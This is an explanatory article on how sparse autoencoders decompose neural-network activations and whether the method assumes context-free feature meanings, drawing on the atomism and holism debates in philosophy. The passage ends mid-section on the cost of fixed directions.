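# Does sparse dictionary learning wrongly assume that network features carry context-free meanings?

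## How a sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items from a long, fixed list. Researchers then try to describe each item in a few words, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a network's behaviour by finding its working parts. It is the usual form of sparse dictionary learning, an older family of methods for describing data as sums of a few components. Critics object that such a description treats the meanings inside a network as self-contained, when what one part means may depend on the other parts and on the context.

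### Activations, neurons and superposition

A transformer, the standard kind of language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. This list is called the residual stream, and its value at any point in the stack is the token's activation vector there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, which each layer reads from through a linear map and adds its output back into. The residual stream at a given layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Some layers copy information between tokens, so the vector for "bridge" soon holds a good deal of information about the sentence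 around it.

The individual numbers in an activation vector are often hard to interpret. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect each number to have its own meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. There is more reason to expect this of neurons, because each one passes through its own nonlinear step, but single neurons often make poor units of analysis too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on Korean text, HTTP requests, scholarly references and English conversations. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic.

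A popular explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the network itself represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in tiny networks with two dimensions for five artificial features. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

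Neighbouring directions in the pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one also picks up about 0.31 of its neighbour's value. This interference does little harm if features are rare, since two neighbours then seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can cut small stray readings to zero. Adding dimensions also helps, because a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses this to bound the number of neurons needed: if at most *k* of *m* features are present at once, on the order of *k*² log *m* neurons are enough to store them all and read each one back, approximately, with a linear probe.

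That result concerns capacity and does not show how much of it trained networks use. Polysemantic neurons do not show this either, because they can arise without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating perfectly perpendicular features away from the neuron axes is enough to produce them. Bricken and colleagues describe another way they can arise, using a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron is active for only one feature and about 0.7 if it is active for two, so training favours the ambiguous neuron.

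### The linear representation hypothesis

Superposition presupposes that features are directions in the first place. That assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, and Garg and colleagues state it as an equation. With $x(\ell)$ for the activation vector that a text $\ell$ produces,

$$x(\ell) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(\ell)\, a_i$$

Here $z_i(\ell)$ is the value of feature $i$ in the text and $a_i$ is the feature's direction. Only the coefficients depend on the text, so context can change how much of $a_i$ goes into the sum but not $a_i$ itself.

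Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give an example in *From superposition to sparse codes*. If the hypothesis holds, the vector for "pink ball" minus the vector for "ball" should roughly equal "pink elephant" minus "elephant", and the difference is the direction for pink, whatever the object. They also tested addition on an image network. The vector for a picture of an elephant plus the vector for a picture of a pink ball came close to the vector for a picture of both. In ten further examples, addition beat the baseline in the network's representation but not in the raw pixels. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small and two objects side by side are an easy case for addition.

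The equation describes how the vector encodes features. Linear accessibility, as Garg and colleagues call it, is the further requirement that a linear probe, a weighted sum of the vector's entries, can recover them. They prove that this requires more neurons than nonlinear decoding, for which a number on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) would be enough. SAEs as researchers build them rely on both the equation and linear accessibility.

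Decomposability is a more basic assumption than linearity. Elhage and colleagues use the term to mean that activations split into features, and that each feature's meaning stays the same whatever values the others take. They rank it as the most important property, because without it nobody could reason about a network piece by piece. It is also the property that the critics doubt.

Researchers disagree about how much of a network the linear representation hypothesis covers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Known counterexamples count against the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute because it claims only that some features are linear, so it gives little reason to expect that the next feature will be. Much of the literature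 still uses the hypothesis as a working assumption to justify linear tools such as SAEs.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Suppose the equation is true and nobody knows the coefficients or the directions. An SAE estimates both from a large collection of activation vectors. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it has two steps:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

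The encoder subtracts a fixed offset $b_d$ from the activation vector $x$, multiplies the result by a matrix, adds a bias, and replaces every negative entry with zero (the ReLU function). Each entry $f_i$ of the output is the activity of one latent, a learned unit of the SAE. The decoder then multiplies each latent's activity by that latent's fixed vector, called its decoder direction, and adds up the results to form a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width, which is normally well above the number of dimensions in $x$.

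Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average, over the data, of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with total activity and so pushes most latents to zero on any one input. It replaces L0, the number of active latents, which changes in whole-number steps and so has no useful gradient for training. The decoder directions need a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each activity in the penalty by the length of its direction.

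In a toy example of the arithmetic, the activation vector is (3, 1) and the dictionary has four latents. For simplicity, the offset $b_d$ is zero, every encoder bias is −1, and each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction.

| Latent | Decoder direction | Encoder weights times input | After bias and ReLU | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | (2, 0) |
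| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | nothing |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 1.6 | (0.96, 1.28) |
| D | (−1, 0) | −3 | 0 | nothing |

The reconstruction is (2.96, 1.28). It is off by 0.04 in one coordinate and 0.28 in the other, so the squared error is 0.08. Two latents are active, so L0 is 2, and their activities sum to 3.6. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.08 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.44.

Another common design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activities, setting the rest to zero. As with the penalty, greater sparsity makes the reconstruction less accurate. With *k* = 1, only latent A would stay active in this example, the reconstruction would be (2, 0), and the squared error would rise to 2.

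The toy vector (3, 1) equals 3 of A plus 1 of B, but it also equals 2.25 of A plus 1.25 of C. Both versions use two latents, and the vector alone gives no reason to prefer either. The L1 penalty favours the second, because its activities add up to 3.5 rather than 4. A real SAE has to find directions that serve billions of vectors at once, which narrows the choice a great deal, but the directions it finds still reflect the sparsity rule as well as the network.

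The encoder weights and the decoder direction of a latent also differ. When Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another small model, the median cosine similarity between the two was only 0.5. Nanda attributes this to the encoder having to distinguish a feature from similar ones, while the decoder has to rebuild the feature's contribution. A latent therefore combines a rule for when it is active with a direction that it adds to the reconstruction.

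### How a latent gets its label

These equations contain no words. To label a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the network, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what they have in common. For one latent in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, the top passages all mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

A dictionary can have millions of latents, too many for people to interpret by hand, so language models do most of the work. Bricken and colleagues showed the model Claude 2 up to 49 short text samples per latent. Ten came from the top of the latent's activation range, 24 came from lower down, and five were random. The other ten contained the tokens that activate the latent most, but in other contexts. Claude wrote an explanation of the latent, then in a new session used only that explanation to predict the latent's activations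 on about sixty new samples. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A member of the team also graded 162 latents and neurons by hand, without knowing which was which, on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the grader could not even form a hypothesis.

A latent's label fits best where the latent is most active. In that study, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the "Arabic script" latent is active. The share is 98% where the latent is strongly active but 25% where it is barely active. Similarly, Templeton and colleagues found that the bridge latent was weakly active on other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. Someone who reads only the passages that activate a latent most strongly will think it is more specific than it is.

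A good score for a label also doesn't by itself show that the latent reflects something the network learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. The median automated score rose because many of the new latents were active on only one particular token, which is very easy to describe. The human grader, whose rubric also covered effects on the model's output, preferred the latents from the intact model. Shi and colleagues cite a similar, more recent finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

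### Latents and features

Results like these are why "latent" and "feature" need separate meanings. Training an SAE produces latents. That a given latent captures a feature, meaning something the studied network itself represents, is a hypothesis about the network and can be false. The latent may reflect a regularity in the text that the network doesn't use, or it may capture only part of a feature or combine several features. The network may also represent features for which the dictionary has no latent.

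The literature often blurs the distinction between an SAE's units and the network's features, because the Anthropic studies of 2023 and 2024 call the units "features". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that many authors now call the unit a "latent" because "feature" has several meanings. There is also no agreed definition of a feature to test latents against. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last but did not commit to it.

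Interventions give better evidence that a latent captures something the network uses. Researchers can subtract a latent's contribution (ablation) or add to it (steering), then run the rest of the network. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. The SAE was trained only on activations, not on their effect on the output, so training did not guarantee that the latent's effect would match its label.

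### What the Anthropic studies set out to do

Researchers have applied sparse decomposition to word vectors since at least 2012, but current SAE research builds mainly on two studies from the AI company Anthropic. In one, Bricken and colleagues used a deliberately simple language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. Replacing the real activations with that dictionary's reconstructions preserved 79% of the neurons' contribution to the model's predictions.

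"Towards Monosemanticity" aims for a decomposition in which each latent has a description of when it is active that holds across varied data, and in which the latent's effects on the output agree with that description. Such a decomposition would let researchers monitor a network for a particular feature or change its behaviour predictably. The paper reports that wider dictionaries split broad latents into narrower ones (one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three), and conjectures that an unlimited dictionary would converge on an idealised set of "true features". It describes its position as agnostic on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

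Some worried at the time that the method would not scale to models people actually use, and so would not help AI safety in practice. Templeton and colleagues addressed this by training dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Some of the others responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and some had labels related to safety, such as deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and security flaws in code. Steering with these latents changed the model's output in ways that fitted their labels. Templeton and colleagues warned against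 reading too much into the mere existence of such latents, and acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the dictionary faithfully captured the model's computations.

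## Atomism, decomposition and holism about meaning

Critics of SAEs take their terms from a much older philosophical debate about whether meanings are self-contained. The debate began with words and thoughts, then moved on in the 1980s and 1990s to neural networks and what it would take for two networks, or one network on two occasions, to represent the same thing.

### Atomism

Semantic atomism is the view that each unit has its meaning independently of whether any other unit has one. On this view, someone could in principle have the word "cat" and no other. The definition comes from *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) adopts this definition and argues that the usual way of building and labelling SAEs suggests atomism.

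Atomists need something outside the rest of the language to give "cat" its meaning, and they usually say it is a causal link with cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) describes two kinds of causal theory, which base the word's meaning either on the occasion when people first named the animal or on what causes people to use the word now. Both have trouble with words like "unless" and "quickly", which have no obvious cause of their own. Theories based on present causes also have trouble with mistakes. If someone sees a fox in poor light and says "cat", a fox caused the word. The atomist has to explain why "cat" doesn't therefore mean "cat or fox", without appealing to what else the speaker believes.

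Labelling a latent raises much the same problem. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Templeton and colleagues' dictionary was also weakly active on other bridges, and we can't tell from a list of its activations whether this weak activity was an error or part of what the latent represents.

### Decomposition

On the decompositional view, complex meanings consist of basic meanings from a common stock. Jerrold Katz and Fodor proposed a theory of this kind in 1963. The meaning of "bachelor", for example, would break down into *man* and *unmarried*.

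Decomposition is a claim about what parts a meaning has, whereas atomism is a claim about whether it depends on other meanings. The two are easy to confuse because both involve small, self-contained pieces. If "bachelor" consists of *man* and *unmarried*, it couldn't have its meaning unless something else meant *man*, so an atomist about words has to reject the analysis. Fodor, who helped to develop decomposition in 1963, spent much of his later career arguing against it and in favour of atomism. One can also combine the two views by being an atomist about the basic meanings only.

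Decomposition is compatible with holism too. In Katz and Fodor's version, each word draws on a few basic meanings, so "bachelor" draws on *man* and "breakfast" doesn't. Suppose instead that every word had some value for every basic meaning, just as every place on a map has a latitude and a longitude. Any two words would then have a definite relation to each other through the basic meanings, and Grindrod thinks this would arguably still be a form of holism.

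Fodor came to think that most meanings have no parts. He pointed out that philosophers had produced few convincing definitions beyond "bachelor" and "vixen", and that there was little evidence of children learning basic meanings first and then combining them. He also raised what he called the residuum problem. If one takes *unmarried* away from "bachelor", *man* is left, which is itself a meaning. Everything red is coloured, so "red" should likewise break down into *coloured* plus whatever distinguishes red from the other colours. Taking *coloured* away should then also leave a possible meaning.

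But it is hard to see how anything could have what distinguishes red from blue without being coloured. If nothing could, the remainder left after removing *coloured* from the meaning of "red" picks out red things by itself. *Coloured* is then redundant, and "red" hasn't really been decomposed. Fodor concluded that the remainder "doesn't seem to be a possible meaning".

Grindrod notes that the problem gets worse if parts come in degrees, as they do when one describes a vector as a sum of scaled directions. If the vector for "king" contains some amount of *royal*, there should be a vector with half that amount, and it is unclear what being half as royal would mean. Grindrod leaves the problem open, but it is less general than Fodor's other objections. It applies to words like "red", whose specific meaning seems to bring the general one with it, but not to "bachelor".

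### Holism

*Meaning Holism* (Dresner, 2012) defines holism as the view that relations among all or many of a language's expressions are "constitutive for linguistic expressions to mean what they do". On this view, "cat" means what it does partly because of how it relates to "dog", "animal", "purr" and many other words.

One argument for meaning holism goes back to W. V. O. Quine, who wrote in 1951 that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". When an experiment contradicts a theory, scientists can give up either the theory or an assumption about the instruments or the sample. Evidence therefore bears on many statements at once. If the meaning of a statement is the evidence that would confirm it, no statement has a meaning entirely of its own.

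Another argument for holism starts from inference. Part of understanding "squirrel" seems to be knowing that squirrels are animals. "Animal" is similarly connected to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia", so the connections soon extend to most of the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument two premises. The first is that some of the inferences people make with a word belong to its meaning, and the second is that if some do, all do. Atomists deny the first premise, while molecularists deny the second and hold that a word's meaning depends only on a few others, as "kill" might depend on "cause" and "die". Molecularists then need a principled way to separate the inferences that belong to a word's meaning from those that merely record facts about the world. Quine argued that there isn't one. Philosophers have since become more optimistic about finding one, but this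 is still controversial.

Donald Davidson's holism is milder. Very roughly, he thought that an interpreter has to assign meanings to all of a speaker's words together, choosing the assignment that makes the speaker's beliefs true as far as possible. Every belief then helps determine what every word means, but a belief can change without changing any meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* give the example of someone who used to think their coffee mug was in the kitchen and now thinks it is in the study. The best interpretation of "mug" is surely the same as before. Similarly, training might settle all of a neural network's features jointly, and each feature could still have a single, stable meaning afterwards.

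### Can two people share a meaning?

The most common complaint about stronger forms of holism is that they lack that stability. Suppose that what people mean by "dog" depends on everything they believe about dogs, pets, mammals and so on. No two people agree about everything, so no two mean quite the same thing by "dog". And because each word's meaning depends on the others, the difference spreads to the rest of their vocabulary. Applied to SAEs, the argument would imply that if two dictionaries differed in even one latent, no latent in the first could mean exactly the same as any latent in the second.

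If holism is true, someone who used to accept "dogs are good pets" and now rejects it hasn't changed their mind, because the sentence no longer means what it did. Two people who seem to disagree about it are talking about different things. Holism also threatens psychological laws. The generalisation that thirsty people who believe there is a glass of water in front of them will try to drink from it makes sense only if many people can share that belief. *Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob, 2020) gives this threat as one of Fodor's two reasons for rejecting holism. The other was that he thought it led to relativism.

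Some holists reply by dividing meaning into two parts, a holistic one for explaining how people think and a more atomistic one, such as reference, for explaining communication. Others reply that only a few beliefs matter on any given occasion. When one person offers another sugar with coffee, it matters that both think sugar is sweet, but not what they believe about how farmers grow it. The most popular reply is that people's meanings only need to be similar, not identical.

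Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that similarity of meaning can't replace identity of meaning. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a theory that let "dead" cover both would get the truth of many sentences wrong. Similarity also doesn't carry over reliably from words to sentences. "Cat" is similar in meaning to "leopard" in "the leopard is on the mat", because both animals are felines. "Leopard" is similar in turn to "explosion" in "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because both are dangerous. Yet nothing in the sentence about the explosion is similar to "cat".

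These examples are a serious problem for anyone who wants similarity to replace identity in a theory of truth conditions. They are less of a problem for explaining how people communicate, since similar meanings are often enough for that. But such an explanation still needs a way to measure how similar two meanings are. The obvious measure is how many beliefs about cats two people share, for instance that cats are mammals and make good pets. According to strict holism, however, they don't share those beliefs either, because they mean different things by "mammal" and "pet".

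### Measuring similarity between networks

Neural networks seemed to offer a solution, because distance between activation vectors is easy to measure. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed state-space semantics, in which a network's concepts are positions in a space of possible activations, and concepts are similar when their positions are close. He illustrated it with a space for faces, in which each dimension corresponds to a property such as nose width, and faces that people find similar are near each other.

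Fodor and Lepore reply that the distances depend on the choice of dimensions. If we replace the width of the nose with the weight of the face's owner, nearby faces no longer look alike. Comparing two minds is harder still, because they would first need the same dimensions. Suppose one person's concept of Nebraska includes its distance from Guadalajara, and another person has never heard of Guadalajara. The two concepts then belong to different spaces, and Churchland's account doesn't define a distance between them. Fodor and Lepore had made the same objection in 1992, when they said that deciding whether two dimensions have the same meaning was the old problem of identity again.

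Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, found a way to compare networks without matching up their dimensions. They give both networks the same *m* inputs and measure the distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network. With $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the vectors that input $i$ produces in the two networks, the similarity of the networks is

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert,\ \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert\big)$$

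taken over all $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of inputs. If three inputs are 3, 4 and 5 units apart in one network and 6, 8 and 10 units apart in the other, the correlation is 1. It makes no difference if one network has two dimensions and the other has ten. Rotating a space, shifting it or changing its scale makes no difference either.

To test the measure, they trained small networks to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received light readings in one of three formats. Others received only the sample's number in the data set, which carried some information because the samples were ordered by colour. Correlations were all above 0.87 between networks with the same input format, above 0.8 between networks with different light-reading formats, and somewhat lower when one network had received sample numbers.

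In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the size of the networks' middle layer from one to ten units. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. The others had an average correlation of 0.934 across different sizes when they had received the same inputs. But the correlation between networks trained on light readings and networks trained on sample numbers was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this is probably because they trained these networks for less time. The results are good evidence that network size needn't matter much, but weaker evidence that networks with different "senses" end up with the same arrangement, especially as two of the three formats for light readings were nearly identical by the same measure before any training. Laakso and Cottrell published a fuller version in 2000.

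Churchland called the method a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore disagree, because they had asked about dimensions of meaning and the dimensions of an activation space are neurons. A measure of whether two brains are in similar states doesn't necessarily measure whether they are thinking similar things. In their example, a certain pattern of activity in a small group of neurons causes an animal to flee. If the same neurons are part of a larger brain, with the same connections to each other, the pattern may have a different function or none, depending on what else they connect to.

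That example counts against treating a pattern of activity as the same representation wherever it occurs. It counts less against the correlation measure, which compares how whole sets of inputs are arranged and doesn't assume that one network is part of the other. Still, Fodor and Lepore are right that a high correlation doesn't prove shared meaning. Laakso and Cottrell know which points to compare because they know which colour sample produced each one. The distances alone don't show that the points have anything to do with colour.

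Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) defend a similar answer for language models in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*. They count these models as holistic because the models represent words by how people use them alongside other words. In their view, two models can represent a word in the same way even if its exact position differs and their spaces have different numbers of dimensions, as long as its nearest neighbours are the same. The word's meaning is then unstable in a worrying sense only if small additions to the language keep changing those neighbours.

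They first tested this on a small scale. They counted which words occur near each other in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, and then added a Hemingway short story of just under 1,500. Every similarity score for "know" changed, as the instability argument predicts, but the changes were tiny. Its similarity to "understand" went from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and its nearest neighbours stayed the same, in the same order. "Glass" changed a great deal. Stein used it only twice, while Hemingway, whose story takes place in a café, used it five times. Its closest neighbours changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table".

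The second test used Word2vec, a small neural network that learns one vector for each word by predicting missing words. Grindrod and colleagues trained it on 143 million words of Wikipedia, then again with 21 million words from an online encyclopedia of philosophy added. The ten nearest neighbours of "can" stayed the same, though two near the bottom of the list swapped places. "Atomism", which appeared nine times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the philosophical ones, kept seven of its ten nearest neighbours. Some of that change may be due to chance, because Word2vec starts from random weights and gives slightly different results each time.

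So this kind of holism doesn't imply that any change alters every meaning. Common words have so many connections that new text barely shifts their meanings, while rare words can change quickly, as one would expect in a real language. But the tests cover only a handful of words, and the method matches neighbours by their spelling. Matching by spelling avoids assuming that "understand" means the same in both models, but the lists then show only that certain strings of letters have the same neighbours. Grindrod and colleagues deliberately set aside whether that amounts to meaning. Latents have no spelling, so anyone comparing two dictionaries has to match latents in some other way, such as by their activity on the same inputs.

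### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

In these tests, each word has a single vector that summarises all its uses. A network can also represent the same thing differently from one use to the next. A related dispute about connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks, was about this kind of variation.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thoughts need reusable parts, as sentences do. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This is easy to explain if the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different order. Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that connectionist models could not explain this unless they copied the structure of a language.

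Smolensky (1988) replied that representations in networks do have parts, but that the parts vary with context. In his best-known example, subtracting the pattern of activity for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee in it should leave the network's representation of coffee. The remainder represents things like a hot brown liquid, a burnt smell, and contact between the liquid and the porcelain. The same subtraction with a can of coffee leaves something like dry granules, and with a coffee tree it leaves beans on a branch. Smolensky thought that these patterns would bear a family resemblance to each other, but would share no single core that represented only coffee.

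The linear representation hypothesis predicts instead that the direction for coffee is the same whatever the container, like the direction for pink in Klindt and colleagues' example. If Smolensky is right, the subtractions give different results, and no single decoder direction can represent coffee in every context.

But Smolensky chose the properties in this example by hand, as an illustration, and an atomist can explain it differently. A full cup differs from an empty one not only in containing coffee but also in containing something hot and liquid. Subtraction picks up all of these differences, so the results for the cup and the can would differ even if the network had one fixed direction for coffee and others for heat, liquid and granules. Deciding between the two accounts would require testing whether anything constant is left once the other differences have been removed.

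Smolensky also describes how the effect of a network's connections depends on what else it has learned. Young children often say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". In Rumelhart and McClelland's model of this, the same connections store every verb. Connections that reliably produce "went" when the vocabulary is small and mostly irregular stop doing so once many regular verbs push the output towards "-ed". The network then has to relearn "went", with stronger connections to cancel the ending. The rest of the vocabulary has changed, while the word "go" and the sentence around it have stayed the same.

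Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, answer that Smolensky's parts don't count as real parts because they needn't have any causal role. The word "John" is physically present whenever the sentence "John loves the girl" is written, so it can affect what happens next. A pattern that a theorist obtains by subtraction needn't be present in the network as a separate state, and if it isn't, it can't cause anything. Fodor and McLaughlin also object that Smolensky shows at most that a network could be built to handle both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". One could equally build a network that handled only one of them, so in their view he hasn't explained why minds are systematic as a matter of law.

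Fodor and Lepore argue that "brown" has to mean the same in "brown dog" as in "brown cat", because otherwise the meanings of the phrases wouldn't follow from the meanings of their words. This is a strong reason to want context-independent parts in a theory of language, but a weaker reason to expect them in a trained network. The network may handle both phrases well because it has seen plenty of examples of each, even though nothing in its design guarantees that it will.

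## Which steps of the method assume fixed meanings

Whether a trained network has context-independent parts is an empirical question, but critics charge that SAEs assume it does. The charge combines four assumptions: that a feature adds the same vector, up to scale, in every context (fixed direction); that one description is true of a latent wherever it is active (fixed label); that a feature is the same unit regardless of which other latents the SAE learned (independence from the dictionary); and that changing a latent has the same effect on the network's output in every context (fixed effect). These assumptions enter at different steps of the method, and any of them could be false while the others were true.

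### From equations to interpretations

The equations fix only the direction of each latent. A latent that adds (0.6, 0.8) in one sentence can add (1.2, 1.6) in another but never (0.8, 0.6). Latents have fixed directions by construction, but the claim that the network's features do too is a hypothesis, which researchers usually state openly. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the assumptions that motivate SAEs. None of the listed assumptions requires a feature to mean anything to a human reader.

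The mathematics adds further assumptions, also about geometry and statistics. Latents can't have negative activity, so the reconstructions fill a cone. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) links this to an implicit assumption that concepts are directions and not, say, points. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), each encoder design favours concepts organised in a particular way and may miss others entirely. SAEs also treat successive tokens as independent, although *Priors in Time* (2025) found that activations correlate strongly with recent context.

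A latent gets a fixed label when someone describes it in words. With a ReLU encoder, a latent is active whenever the activation vector lies on one side of a flat boundary, which is the same for every text. The boundary only sorts vectors, but the label implies that all the passages whose vectors fall on the active side share something a short description can capture. Training does not guarantee this, so Bricken and colleagues had to check it latent by latent.

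Researchers assume that a latent's meaning is independent of the dictionary when they treat latents as the network's own parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members don't break down further). The training loss doesn't require any of these properties. It is computed for the dictionary as a whole, so the best direction for one latent depends on what the others already cover.

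In a TopK SAE, whether a latent is active depends on the other latents, even after training. In the earlier toy example with *k* = 1, latent C is inactive only because latent A is more active. Removing A from the dictionary makes C active on the same input, even though the network has not changed.

Anthropic's team has been cautious about equating latents with the network's own parts. In a January 2024 update in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team reported that it kept finding interpretable features but lacked clear evidence that they were the "true features". It left open whether features are "just a pragmatically useful abstraction".

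Steering assumes that a latent has the same effect in every context. There is a good argument for this assumption in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, because the neurons they decomposed feed almost directly into the output. Apart from a rescaling step, a latent raises or lowers the score of each possible next token by an amount roughly proportional to its activity. They also held the Arabic latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, and the resulting text fitted the label. But they noted that even in this model, a latent might be active only where other latents make the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely, in which case its real effect would be small.

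Deeper models have nonlinear steps between the latent and the output. Suppose a later neuron outputs ReLU(*s* − 2), where *s* is its total input. Adding 1 to *s* changes nothing if *s* was 0, but raises the output by 1 if *s* was 3. Adding the same vector can therefore have different effects in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that for larger models they have no "watertight argument" even for the weaker claim that stronger activations have larger effects.

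### Why "bank" is not a counterexample

An SAE decomposes activation vectors rather than words, and by the time it receives the vector for a word, attention has usually added information from earlier in the text. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) notes that "bank" starts with the same lookup vector in "central bank" and "river bank" but can acquire different hidden vectors. So the fact that words change their meaning with context doesn't show that a list of fixed meanings can't describe a language model.

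In a toy example, three dimensions stand for the word "bank", finance and water. The lookup vector for "bank" is (2, 1, 1), a mixture of both senses. After "she paid the cheque into the", attention adds (0, 2, −1). After "they tied the boat to the", it adds (0, −1, 2). The dictionary has one latent for each dimension and no biases.

| Text before "bank" | Activation vector | Word latent | Finance latent | Water latent |
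|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| She paid the cheque into the | (2, 3, 0) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| They tied the boat to the | (2, 0, 3) | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The representation of "bank" changes a lot from row to row, but each latent's direction and label stay the same. A network can therefore represent a word very differently in different contexts even if its features have the same meaning in all of them.

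Something similar happens in real models. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compared the most active latent for the word "space" in two contexts. In one, the latent promoted tokens such as "flight" and "gravity"; in the other, tokens such as "Layout" and "vacated". This is only an illustration, and the paper treats two other words, "save" and "ball", in the same way.

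Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, followed the word "bank" through the layers of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used independent component analysis, an older technique that finds at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. Their paragraph about a woman named Maya uses "bank" twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. All four vectors were identical at the input. By layer 10, the strongest components for the bank where Maya deposits a cheque included "Department" and "Investment", while those for the grassy bank included "Crouch, Sit", "Body Movement" and "Area, Field". A mixture of components for the scene represented the river sense, which had no component of its own. These components aren't SAE latents, but the lesson applies to SAEs too.

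The last "bank" in the paragraph is "a bank of earth holding the river in place", and its components were still partly financial. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at that point it had received only a description of a bank with counters and vaults, followed by "then a bank". A labeller who reads on to "earth" may wrongly conclude that a financial latent misfired, when its activation fit the text so far.

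### The price of fixed directions

In the toy example, each use of "bank" needs two active latents. A sparser solution gives each sense its own latent, one pointing along (2, 3, 0) and the other along (2, 0, 3). Only one latent is then active at a time, and the total activity falls from 5 to √13, or about 3.6. But this solution needs a wider dictionary. If 1,000 words can each occur in texts on 50 subjects, giving every combination its own latent takes 50,000 latents, compared with 1,050 if words and subjects have separate, reusable latents.

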